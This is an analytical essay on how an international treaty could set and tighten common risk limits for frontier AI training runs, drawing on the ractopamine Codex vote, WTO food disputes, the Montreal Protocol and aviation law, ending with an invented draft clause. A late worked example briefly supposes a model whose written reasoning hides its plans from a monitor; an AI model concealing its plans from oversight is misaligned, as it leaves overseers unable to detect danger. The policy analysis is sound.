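It can be impossible to respect two states' choices about the same training run. Suppose one state accepts a risk of one in 1,000 from a run on its territory, while its neighbour accepts at most one in a million. If the run carries a risk of one in 10,000 to both, approving it overrides the neighbour's choice, and stopping it overrides the first state's. A tribunal that examined only the states' reasons could find both governments reasonable and still not know whether to allow the run.

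A deal like the one over beef quotas would not solve this either. That deal worked because American farmers could raise some cattle without hormones, so the EC never had to accept the risk it objected to. An AI developer might offer its neighbours a safer training plan, but if the remaining risk still exceeded their limit, access to other markets would not make them safer. The treaty therefore needs a common limit for dangers that cross borders, even if it leaves other risks to each state.

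### Complaints that an approval was too lax

WTO members use the SPS Agreement to challenge measures they consider too strict. It gives them no equivalent way to complain that another state's food rules are too weak, because they can restrict imports from that state instead. A state threatened by someone else's training run has no such defence, so an AI tribunal would also need to hear claims that an approval was too lax.

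Most of the tests could be reversed to review approvals. The approving state would have to show a risk assessment that covered harm abroad and explain any decision to approve a run after refusing a similar one. Article 5.6 would become a rule against approving a run if a reasonably available alternative would be significantly safer and provide much the same benefit. The complaining state would need access to the application to show what was wrong with the approval.

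Letting states rely on minority scientific opinion would favour approval, however, if refusals and approvals received the same lenient review. Suppose respectable estimates of a training run's risk range from one in 500 to one in 100,000, and the common limit is one in 10,000. One state could refuse the run by relying on the highest estimate, while another approved it by relying on the lowest. Both decisions might survive a review of their reasoning, but the developer would then train the model in the state that had approved it.

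A drafter could correct this by reviewing approvals more strictly than refusals. The approving state would have to answer every respectable risk estimate above the limit, either by finding a flaw in it or by adding safeguards. A state that weighs costs against benefits would object, with some justification, that this gave pessimists a veto. The rule would be fairer if the pessimists' estimates had to pass the same test of coherent reasoning, so that a high estimate without a sound method could not block a run.

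Timing would matter more for AI than it does for beef. The first hormones appeal ended about 20 months after the WTO set up the panel. A training run could finish in much less time, so a ruling that its approval was unlawful could come after the model existed. The treaty could automatically pause a run when a member filed a plausible complaint, but a rival could then use complaints to cause delay. Limiting the pause to a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, would reduce that temptation, if the tribunal could decide in time.

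## Adopting a common limit by vote, as the Codex did for ractopamine

If members need a common limit for dangers that cross borders but cannot agree on one, they could vote on it. The Codex Alimentarius Commission did this in July 2012 for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. It voted 69 to 67, with seven abstentions, to limit how much of the drug may remain in meat. The EU, China and Russia, which had opposed the limits, kept their bans.

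### What a Codex standard does

The UN's food and health agencies, FAO and WHO, created the Codex in the early 1960s to protect consumers and ensure fair trade in food. By 2012 it had 184 member states plus the EU, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012). The Codex sets limits on drug residues in food but does not decide whether farmers may use a drug. Its standards are voluntary, but they gained force in 1995, when national food rules based on them came to be presumed lawful under the new WTO agreements.

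A draft standard passes through eight steps, ending with adoption by the full Codex Alimentarius Commission. Independent experts on the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) provide the scientific advice on drug residues. In 1995 the Commission adopted principles that gave science the main role in its decisions but allowed it to consider other factors, so both sides in the ractopamine dispute could appeal to them.

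### Six volunteers and a safety factor of 50

JECFA based its safe daily intake on a study of six healthy volunteers. It took 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight as a dose with no effect on the heart, then divided it by a safety factor of 50, which combined 10 for differences between people with 5 for especially sensitive people and the small sample. JECFA rounded the result down from 1.34 to 1 microgram per kilogram, or 60 micrograms a day for a person weighing 60 kilograms (FAO, 2010).

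From this and data on residues, JECFA recommended limits of 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. It estimated that meat at these limits would give a consumer at most about 50 micrograms a day. JECFA confirmed its recommendations in 2006.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reached a different conclusion from the same study. According to EFSA's *Safety evaluation of ractopamine* (2009), researchers had designed the study only to choose doses for a larger one, and it was not blinded, so expectations could have affected the results. EFSA was not convinced that even the lowest dose had no effect.

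The sample was also very small, with only six volunteers. Even if none of them had reacted to a dose, the upper bound on the share of people who might react would be about 39%, with 95% confidence, from solving (1 − *p*)⁶ = 0.05. The study measured changes in heart function instead of counting reactions, so this calculation only illustrates the limits of such a small sample.

JECFA had allowed for the small sample in its safety factor. EFSA thought a larger factor would not solve the problem, because with so many uncertainties any choice would be "more or less arbitrary". It concluded that the study could not support a safe daily intake or, therefore, any residue limits. EFSA did not find that the residues were harmful, and it agreed with JECFA that ractopamine was unlikely to cause cancer.

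The dispute was partly about who loses when data are poor. JECFA's approach was to set a lower limit, so exporters could sell meat that met it, whereas EFSA's was to set no limit, which left exporters with no international standard to cite against a ban.

The EU had banned such growth promoters in 1996, long before EFSA examined ractopamine. In 2007, the EU cited the ban to oppose sending the limits to the full Codex Commission for adoption. The Codex committee on veterinary drugs noted that this was not a scientific argument and sent the limits on. The European Commission then asked EFSA whether there were "any scientific grounds for concern". The study was just as weak even if, as one may suspect, the European Commission was looking for reasons to keep the ban.

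JECFA's secretariat objected that EFSA had reviewed only JECFA's published assessment, not the original data. EFSA's opinion contradicts this. It reports that the manufacturer supplied the original studies, and it includes a further statistical analysis. Four of the five experts on the JECFA panel that reconsidered the residues in 2010 worked in what were then EU countries, so the dispute was not simply between European and American scientists.

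### China's objection

China was worried about offal, which its consumers eat more often. It submitted three studies in which pigs had eaten feed containing ractopamine for 30 days. In one, livers contained 63 to 106 micrograms of the drug per kilogram twelve hours after the last medicated feed, above the proposed limit of 40. Only one liver was still above 40 after a day. But the lungs contained more ractopamine than the livers or kidneys, and it was still detectable there after nine days.

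JECFA replied that people generally eat lung instead of other meat, so the higher residues in lung were not a health concern. It also assumed that farmers used the drug as recommended, and left misuse to governments. In the hormones dispute, the WTO's appeal judges had allowed states to consider misuse, so a government could accept JECFA's calculation and still think JECFA had left out a relevant risk.

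Other states objected to using drugs merely to make animals grow. Singapore had suggested breeding leaner animals instead (Shih, 2012, *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate*). A better study of the human heart might have satisfied EFSA, but it would not have answered China's question about lungs or persuaded a government that saw no good reason to use the drug.

### From deadlock to a two-vote majority

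The proposed limits reached the final step in 2008, but the Codex failed to agree on them that year or in the next two years. After the 2010 session, an informal group of 11 members, including the United States, the EU and China, tried to find a compromise and failed.

According to the official record of the July 2011 session, which the University of Reading reproduces, supporters said that JECFA had reviewed the limits three times and that the Codex could revise them if new data appeared. They feared that ignoring JECFA's advice would set a bad precedent. The American delegation added that no government would have to let its own farmers use ractopamine. The US trade office (USTR, 2011) argued that countries unable to do their own assessments needed the standard.

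The EU said it respected JECFA but could not ignore EFSA. China said it could consider adopting the limits if JECFA completed the risk assessment for lungs and resolved the safety issues. Opponents also pointed out that the EU and China together ate more than 70% of the world's pork, so a standard that both rejected would damage the Codex's credibility.

The United States called for a vote on the limits. Codex rules require members to make every effort to reach consensus before voting, and they disagreed about whether they had done so. They therefore voted on whether to hold the vote, and decided against it by 68 to 59, with nine abstentions. Some of those who opposed holding a vote were willing to accept the limits, so the result doesn't show how many members thought ractopamine unsafe.

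A year later, Ghana asked for a vote. According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), members agreed by 68 to 64 to proceed, then adopted the limits by 69 to 67. If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have tied. JECFA still had not finished its work on a limit for lung tissue, so the vote came before the Codex had met China's stated condition.

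The ballot was secret, at the EU's request. In 1995 the United States had wanted a secret ballot on growth hormones, and the European Community's observer had called secrecy regrettable. Secrecy can protect a small state from pressure by a large trading partner. But it also prevents anyone from holding a government to a limit it voted for, which would be a serious drawback in a treaty on training runs.

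### What the outvoted states did

The EU responded the next day. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) repeated that the data were insufficient and that risks to health "cannot be ruled out". It said that China, Russia, India and others would also refuse to approve the drug. In October the Council of the European Union (2012), which represents the member governments, confirmed the ban and declared that adopting standards by slim majorities undermined their credibility. An earlier draft, the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), had also suggested either suspending work on a standard until members reached consensus or requiring a large majority.

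Russia soon blocked American meat over ractopamine, affecting about $500 million of exports, according to Food Safety News' *U.S. and Russia spar over ractopamine in pork and beef*. The United States was the leading supporter of the Codex limit of 10 micrograms per kilogram, but its own limits were looser. The same article gives them as 30 for beef and 50 for pork.

In a January 2020 trade agreement, China promised the United States to carry out a risk assessment of ractopamine. Opportimes reported that China had not done so by June 2026 and that its ban was still in place. This makes it doubtful that finishing the work on lungs would have changed China's vote, though much of the information about China's conduct comes from American pork producers, who want the ban lifted.

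Exporters have adapted to the strict buyers. The Meat Institute, an American industry group, says all US pork destined for China now comes from programmes that verify it is free of ractopamine. Argentina went further and banned the drug in pigs in November 2026. Diario Huarpe's *El SENASA prohibió la ractopamina en cerdos en todo el país* (2026) reports that the country's pork industry had asked for the ban to make exporting easier.

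Taiwan moved towards the Codex limits. UDN's *美豬、美牛瘦肉精禁令爭議20年 民進黨如何從零檢出轉向國際標準* describes how the Democratic Progressive Party insisted on zero residues in 2012. In 2020, now in government, it cited the Codex limit when it announced that it would admit pork containing ractopamine from 2021. President Tsai Ing-wen said that the party had changed its position once an international standard existed. Taiwan has since agreed to align its remaining limits with the Codex under a trade deal with the United States. American pressure probably mattered at least as much as the standard, but the standard gave the government a reason it could defend in public.

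Codex limits are voluntary, and WTO law lets a state be stricter if it can justify this, so none of the bans is simply a breach. *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012) predicted that the vote would lead to a WTO case, which the countries with bans would probably lose. It also asked whether a standard adopted by such a narrow vote should carry the same weight as one adopted by consensus. The promises from China and Taiwan do not settle that question, because the United States obtained them through bilateral bargaining.

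### The votes on hormones and zilpaterol

The Codex has also voted on limits for growth hormones and for zilpaterol, a drug that promotes growth in cattle.

| Limits | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes in favour, without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth hormones, 1995 | 33 | 29 | 7 | 53% |
| Ractopamine, 2012 | 69 | 67 | 7 | 51% |
| Zilpaterol, 2023 | 88 | 49 | 11 | 64% |

The European Community kept its hormone ban despite the 1995 vote, a defeat at the WTO and American retaliation. At the same 1995 session, members voted 33 to 31 to adjourn the debate on bovine somatotropin, a hormone treatment for cattle. Seventeen years later, they still had no consensus, and the proposed limits remained at the final step before adoption.

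The dispute over zilpaterol began before JECFA had assessed the drug. In 2012 the EU and others opposed asking for an assessment, arguing that it would waste resources because the EU would block consensus whatever the result. The United States thought it wrong to prejudge the science, and the Codex went ahead with the request. In November 2022 members voted to advance the proposed residue limits but not to skip the remaining steps. They adopted the limits a year later, according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023). Leprêtre (2024) lists China, Thailand and Norway among the states that joined the EU in opposing them.

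The larger majority for zilpaterol is harder to dismiss as an accident of who attended. But it was still less than two-thirds, and the EU had said eleven years earlier that evidence would not change its position.

### Whether consensus would have done better

Consensus would probably not have produced a ractopamine standard. EFSA had ruled out deriving any limit from the existing data, so the EU could not have accepted a slightly lower number as a compromise. Even a better study might not have persuaded the EU, because its law banned the drug for growth promotion and its governments also objected on animal welfare grounds. The vote at least gave governments without their own experts a limit to adopt, and gave exporters a stronger argument against bans.

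Members might have complied with a standard adopted by consensus, but it could only have required what the EU and China were already willing to do. They could perhaps have agreed on how to measure residues, or on labels that let importers refuse the meat. Either would have been useful without settling how much ractopamine is safe to eat.

For AI, which side lost the vote would matter more than it did for ractopamine. The states that lost over ractopamine wanted stricter rules and could protect their consumers by refusing the meat. If an international body voted for a strict limit on training runs, the losers would be states that wanted to allow riskier ones, and any that ignored the result would expose everyone else to the risk. Suppose 20 members vote 11 to 9 for a risk limit of one in 10,000, and the only two members with frontier developers are among the nine. If both ignore the result,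 the limit does not stop any frontier runs.

A drafter could at least put each dispute to a separate vote. Members could vote first on whether the evidence supports any estimate of the risk, then on which dangers the estimate must cover, and then on the limit. In the ractopamine case, EFSA's objection would have come up in the first vote and China's in the second. Separate votes would not have made the EU accept the drug, but they would have shown whether members doubted the evidence or disliked the drug's purpose.

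The treaty also has to specify what happens if no limit wins enough votes. When the Codex failed to adopt one in 2011, each state kept its own rules. Members that wanted no restrictions would gain by blocking every proposal if training runs could go ahead without a common limit, while members that wanted no runs would gain by blocking if runs had to wait for one. The drafters could write a temporary limit into the treaty, to apply until members adopted another. They would have to agree on the temporary limit before any state joined, but a state that could not accept it would at least know this before it was bound.

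## Keeping the standard from falling to what the least strict member accepts

A common limit can depend as much on what happens when a vote fails as on how many votes are needed to pass it. Suppose five members accept different risks of catastrophe from a training run: one in 100 for A, one in 1,000 for B, one in 10,000 for C, one in 100,000 for D and one in a million for E. If runs can go ahead without a common limit, each member votes against any limit stricter than its own. If they cannot, each votes against any looser limit. The table gives the strictest limit that could pass in the first case and the loosest in the second.

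| If no limit passes | All five must agree | Four of five | Three of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs go ahead | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| No run goes ahead | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Changing the default makes the limit 10,000 times stricter under unanimity but has no effect under a simple majority, where the members end up with C's limit either way. The default therefore matters more when a limit needs more votes.

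Real members might compromise, even though unanimity lets them hold out. If A feared the others' unregulated runs, it might accept one in 500 to get a treaty at all.

The voting rule for approving each run can also override the limit. Members could adopt a limit of one in 10,000 by majority vote, but if every approval then needed unanimity, E would block any run with a risk above one in a million. A temporary limit could easily become permanent. If the treaty started with a limit of one in 10,000 and required four votes to change it, the limit would stay there, because only A and B would vote to loosen it and only D and E would vote to tighten it.

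### Why high compliance may mean little

Members that adopted A's limit would probably keep to it, and could then point to their perfect record. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, warned against treating such records as success. Other scholars had found that states generally keep their treaty promises with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement was not very important. The paper compares their reasoning to that of a school board member who judges orchestras by counting mistakes at concerts. After her district cuts rehearsals by 75%, she finds that its orchestras play as accurately as a rival district's and decides that rehearsals are useless, though her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

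States also choose how deep a treaty to attempt. Downs and colleagues define depth as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two countries with 100% tariffs, deeper promised cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the treaty's benefits. The threat of two periods of retaliation can support a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. Those figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning applies to any treaty that requires states to give up something valuable.

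Suppose developers in member states plan 20 training runs, and 12 of them carry a risk above one in 10,000 but none above one in 100. Under a limit of one in 100, all 20 runs comply without any changes. Under a limit of one in 10,000, developers might make nine of the 12 riskier runs safer and ignore the treaty for the other three. Compliance would fall to 85%, but the stricter limit would have reduced the risk of nine runs, while the looser limit would have reduced none.

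Nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, and Downs and colleagues admit that their ways of estimating it are crude. The scholars they criticise also reasonably attribute many breaches to ambiguous treaties or to governments lacking the means to comply. An AI developer might break a testing rule because the protocol was unclear. But clearer drafting won't help much if a government breaks a limit to stay ahead of a rival.

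### When frontier states stay out

A strict limit reduces risk only if it applies to the states where developers train frontier models. The economist Scott Barrett has described a trade-off between strictness and participation in environmental treaties, which can often either attract many states by requiring little of each or require a lot of a few.

Suppose developers carry out ten frontier runs a year, six in A, three in B and one in C, and each run carries the highest risk its government accepts. The risks add up to about 6.3% a year. If a treaty sets a limit of one in 10,000 per run, and B joins but A stays out, the total falls only to about 6.0%, because nearly all the risk comes from A. If the limit is one in 200 and A joins, the total falls to about 3.3%.

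The looser treaty is much better for everyone's safety, but D and E would be endorsing runs 500 and 5,000 times as risky as they think acceptable. They might still sign if they expected the limit to tighten later. Without a way to tighten it, they would be giving A's runs new respectability.

### Minimum standards and notified differences

The simplest safeguard is to make the common standard a minimum that members may exceed. Unlike WTO food law, the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets any party take stricter measures without giving a scientific justification.

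If the common standard is a floor, a weak one doesn't lower the rules in strict states. E could ban risky runs on its own territory whatever limit the others chose, but it would still bear the risk from runs in A.

Aviation law makes deviations from international standards visible. Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, requires a state whose rules differ from an international standard to notify the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) immediately. Other states do not have to recognise an aircraft's airworthiness certificate if the requirements behind it fall below the minimum standards, so the airlines of a state that falls short may be unable to fly abroad.

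Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* recommends ICAO as a model for AI and credits its framework with helping to bring accident rates to historic lows. Better aircraft and engines also contributed, so the accident record is weak evidence that the duty to notify itself improved safety. The duty also depends on states reporting their own shortcomings honestly.

For AI, state A would have to announce that it accepted a risk of one in 100 when the standard was one in 10,000. This would embarrass A and warn its neighbours, but they could not turn away a dangerous model as they can an unsafe aircraft. The Chicago negotiators also agreed on technical matters such as weather reporting and pilots' licences, and left the commercial dispute over routes and fares largely to deals between pairs of countries. AI negotiators cannot separate the two in this way, because a limit on training runs is both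 a safety rule and a commercial restriction.

### Tightening a limit without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol started modestly and became strict. In 1987 its parties agreed only to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They later tightened the treaty to require developed countries to cut consumption to 25% of the 1986 level by 1994 and to zero by 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential.

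The parties made these cuts through "adjustments", which bind every party without new ratification. A proposal has to circulate for six months before the meeting, and the parties have to try for consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), those agreed on 7 December 1995 were to take effect for all parties eight months later, on 5 August 1996.

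The original voting rule gave heavy users more power by requiring the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced that condition with the two separate majorities, as UNEP's text of the amendment shows. An AI treaty could similarly require separate majorities of the states with frontier developers and the states without them. But if only two members had frontier developers, either could block any change, because a majority of that group would require both. That first group would have to be larger for the rule to work, perhaps by including states that make advanced chips.

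Adjustments can tighten limits only on substances that the Protocol already covers. To control a new substance, the parties need an amendment, which binds only states that ratify it. An AI treaty with the same division could quickly lower its limit for cyberattacks but might take years to cover a danger its drafters had not foreseen. In an example from *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, states could decline to accept new substances. Of 20 such substances, Australia had accepted none, India eight and China 11.

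The ozone treaty also had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, scientists could measure the ozone layer, and the Protocol restricted trade with states that stayed out. Binding adjustments made the limits easier to tighten, but they don't explain why so many governments wanted to tighten them.

Members have to agree on such a power at the beginning, because states that benefit from consensus can use it to block a later change. In the UN climate talks, the draft rules of procedure allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort, which Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* calls unremarkable for the UN. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and their allies objected, according to Sentient Media, and the parties have since applied the rules only provisionally, without the part on voting.

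### The nuclear amendment that became a declaration

The Convention on Nuclear Safety had no comparable way to tighten its rules. In December 2013, after the Fukushima meltdowns, Switzerland proposed an amendment on the design and construction of nuclear plants (IAEA, *Summary Report*, 2015). In 2014, two-thirds of the parties present and voting agreed to hold a diplomatic conference on it.

Diplomats told Reuters that Russia and the United States opposed the amendment (*U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*), which needed a two-thirds majority to be adopted. One European diplomat described the opponents' position as "a matter of national sovereignty" (elEconomista, *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*). There was also a worry that the change could stall in national parliaments.

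According to the IAEA, the conference's president proposed a declaration in February 2015 after it became clear that the Swiss amendment would not win consensus. The parties adopted this Vienna Declaration unopposed. It endorsed the amendment's main ideas, including upgrades to old plants, as a political commitment, not a treaty obligation.

*International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, by the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, called the result a success for Switzerland. That is partly fair, because the declaration covered all the parties at once, including those that might never have ratified an amendment. But Switzerland had wanted a legal duty, and ENSI had an obvious reason to present the substitute favourably. A better test is whether any operator improved a plant because of the declaration, which its adoption by consensus does not show.

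AI diplomacy has already produced a similar text without first attempting a binding one. Under the French-led "Paris call" of November 2026, companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents but they would never work without regulators to follow up.

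### Making access to markets depend on the standard

States without frontier developers could pressure companies directly. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. Under it, countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members would admit AI products to their combined markets only after testing and independent audits. Companies would then have a reason to meet the standard even if their own governments did not require it.

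Suppose a new model would earn $20 billion in its first year. Meeting the standard would cost $500 million and delay release everywhere by two months, which would cost another $3.3 billion, for a total of $3.8 billion. If the coalition's markets account for 30% of earnings, or $6 billion, the developer makes more money by complying, but if they account for 15%, or $3 billion, it makes more by leaving them. The coalition therefore has to account for a large share of earnings, and each additional requirement makes leaving more attractive.

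Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks it unrealistic to pursue this kind of leverage and argues that safety advocates in these countries should work on using AI well at home. Dependence on foreign models supports his scepticism. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites the American order of June 2026 as a sign that decisions in Washington can cut off foreign governments' access to models. A country whose hospitals and banks run on a model would also find it hard to threaten to exclude that model.

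Even a credible threat would mostly affect the release of models. A developer could train a dangerous model, use it internally for research, and never release it in coalition countries. To influence training as well, the coalition would have to exclude all of a developer's products unless every training run met the standard, including runs for models the developer did not plan to release there. The coalition would also need a way to find out about those runs.

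### How proposals for AI would set and change limits

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, with approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². An Executive Council could change these thresholds, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues keep the council small because an agreement is easier to modify when fewer parties have to consent. If both members had to agree to a change, the stricter one could block any loosening of the ban. But other states would have no vote on a risk they shared unless the council admitted them.

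Scher and colleagues propose a threshold low enough to prohibit new training runs on the scale of some existing models, and they acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for the agreement. Frontier states staying out is a bigger threat to their proposal than members weakening it.

In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a more gradual approach, in which states would first adopt a general convention and then a protocol with specific duties, possibly starting with a core group. A council would take the political decisions, a commission would provide scientific advice, and an agency would set standards and monitor them. Singapore's proposed convention would also start with institutions. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the country's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan,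 thinks it is too late to ask for a safety pause.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews proposals whose lowest compute thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. One proposal would have its parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review its threshold. Two other researchers think regulators should revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months. The review's own proposal would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development if they found the risks unacceptable.

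| Design | Who decides | How the standard could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Small executive council | The United States and China at first | Both agree to loosen it, whatever other states want |
| Framework convention with protocols | A political council, with scientific advice | Members never adopt a demanding protocol |
| Yearly meeting of all parties | The parties | The meeting ends without agreement |
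| Network of safety institutes | Technical staff | Governments appoint more lenient staff |
| National regulators with an international monitor, as in Belfield's plan | Each state, within common rules | The monitor certifies a lax regime |

A threshold of computing power can also weaken even if no one changes it, because better algorithms let developers get more from the same computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a run at a fixed threshold of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁴ at the start. The standard would then be eight times looser simply because members had failed to agree on a revision.

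Drafters could prevent this by making the threshold fall on a schedule unless members voted to stop it. The Montreal Protocol used similar schedules, so parties did not need a new decision for each cut. But if algorithms improved more slowly than the drafters expected, the schedule would restrict harmless runs. States with frontier developers would want a realistic way to stop it, such as a simple majority vote after an independent assessment.

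### Signs of a diluted draft

A draft can sound strict and still let the least strict member do what it already planned. The wording in the table is invented.

| Wording in a draft | What to ask |
|---|---|
| "Appropriate safeguards against significant risks" | Who decides what is appropriate or significant if members disagree? |
| "Developers shall assess their models and confirm that the risk is acceptable" | Can anyone else reject the assessment? |
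| "Reviewers shall consider all available evidence" | What happens if the important evidence is missing? |
| "Members may grant exceptions for national needs" | Does anyone besides the member have to agree? |
| "The parties shall review the limit every two years" | Can they tighten it over one member's objection? |

None of these signs is conclusive. An undefined adjective is more worrying when the applicant gets to interpret it. British safety law depends on the vague phrase "reasonably practicable", but inspectors and courts can disagree with an operator about what it requires.

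The best way for negotiators to check the draft is to apply it to real cases, such as the last 20 frontier training runs. They could ask which runs the draft would have refused or changed, using only the evidence that existed before each began. If it would have refused or changed none, the runs may all have been safe enough, or the draft may require nothing. To help tell which, negotiators could add a few invented applications that every delegation agrees should fail. If those pass too, the draft is too weak. If the draft would have refused all 20 real runs, the states that hosted them are unlikely to sign it.

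## A draft clause applied to one application

A negotiator can test a draft by working through one application and seeing whether the text produces an answer. The clause below, invented for illustration, sets a common limit for training runs in the top capability tier. Its numbers are not recommendations.

1. Reviewers shall place a run in the top tier unless they are at least 95% confident that the model could not create a new kind of catastrophic danger.
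2. The applicant must persuade reviewers that a top-tier run meets sentences 3 and 4, and missing evidence counts against the applicant.
3. Reviewers must be at least 95% confident that the run's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe (at least 10,000 deaths) is no higher than one in 10,000.
4. The total yearly risk, including the chance that the applicant's argument is flawed, must also be no higher than one in 10,000.
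5. Reviewers shall count deaths in every country, but not the run's benefits or other developers' plans.
6. If reviewers disagree about a figure, they shall use the median of their estimates.
7. Reviewers shall approve a run that meets sentences 3 and 4, and no run may start without their approval.
8. If reviewers refuse a run, a council of members may authorise its first stage by a two-thirds vote, with published reasons.

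Sentence 3 limits how likely reviewers are to be wrong about the risk, and sentence 4 limits how much danger they accept if they are wrong.

### The closest existing texts

The EU's Code of Practice, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, is the nearest text for the tier. It requires capability tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the developer's model has not reached. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers following the Code, shows how specific a tier can be. A model reaches its higher cyber tier when it can solve half of the challenges that would take a median human expert 40 hours. A compute threshold would be easier to check, but proposals differ on where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which give figures. Those four would prohibit training above levels that range from 10²⁴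 to 10²⁷ operations.

American drug law comes closest to sentences 2 and 7. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further. Its first article gives uncertainty about when progress would produce superintelligence as the reason for forbidding anything that would "materially advance" towards it.

Talks that need consensus usually have the opposite default. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that any one of the 128 states in a weapons convention could block a deal on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026 the states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, so those that want to develop such weapons lose nothing from the delay.

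The limit in sentence 3 matches Britain's upper limit on the risk to any one member of the public, but British regulators did not choose that figure with accidents that kill 10,000 people in mind. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and that current AI standards deal almost entirely with process. METR's template gives, as an example of a tolerance, a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That is 1,000 times the limit in the clause, though for a harm that might kill nobody. The nearest equivalent of the 95% confidence requirement comes from drug trials, which conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug.

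The Code partly addresses the possibility that a developer's argument is flawed. The developer must add a safety margin and report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for going ahead would no longer hold. Sentence 4 would also require it to estimate how likely those conditions are, which the Code does not.

Sentence 5 lets reviewers count only harm, as the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 does. The Code makes one exception based on rivals' models. A developer need not meet the Code's security commitment for a model less capable than one that anybody can already download. This exception at least specifies a baseline, whereas Ziosi and colleagues found that developers who measure marginal risk use different baselines, including human performance. Sentence 8 resembles the Montreal Protocol's exemption for uses of CFCs that the parties agreed were essential.

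Members might prefer to put the numbers in an annex that they can change more easily. Scher and colleagues kept theirs in the main text to make the draft concrete, but thought a real agreement might leave such details out. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, left the details of inspections to agreements between each state and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### The application

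Suppose a developer applies to train a model that reviewers think has a 20% chance of being able to invent and carry out new kinds of cyberattack. Sentence 1 allows at most a 5% chance, so the run belongs in the top tier. In its safety case, the developer claims a yearly catastrophe risk of one in a million, relying on a sealed data centre and software that monitors the model's written reasoning.

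Reviewers put the chance that this argument is flawed at 5%. They could reach such a figure by following Ord and colleagues, who divide an argument into its background theory, its description of the case and its calculations. Suppose reviewers see a 2% chance that the theory is wrong, because written reasoning may not reveal what a model is planning. They also see a 2.5% chance that the applicant has described the data centre wrongly, perhaps by missing a contractor's network connection, and a 0.5% chance of a serious error in the calculations. The chance that all three parts hold is 0.98 × 0.975 × 0.995, or about 95%.

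Research on errors makes 5% look plausible but cannot confirm it. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results were wrong, largely because of rounding and copying mistakes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* uses such evidence to suggest that the safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider had between a one in 10 and a one in 100 chance of being in error. But many small mistakes would not change a paper's conclusion.

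Reviewers estimate that the yearly risk is one in 1,000 if the argument is flawed. The flawed-argument formula then gives 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001, which is about 51 in a million, or one in 20,000. About 98% of that total comes from the possibility of a flaw.

### Three members and the clause

A precautionary member with a limit of one in a million refuses, because the total is 51 times its limit. If it had required only 95% confidence that the risk was within its limit, it would have had to approve, since reviewers are 95% confident that the risk is exactly one in a million.

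A cost-benefit member thinks a catastrophe would be 5,000 times as bad as the run would be good. Under the error-cost rule, it approves any run with a risk of catastrophe below about one in 5,000. The total risk here is a quarter of that, so it approves. This works only because the member has put a finite value on the loss. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, and suggests avoiding this difficulty with the British principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable. But under that principle, no precaution would be too expensive if it prevented an infinite loss.

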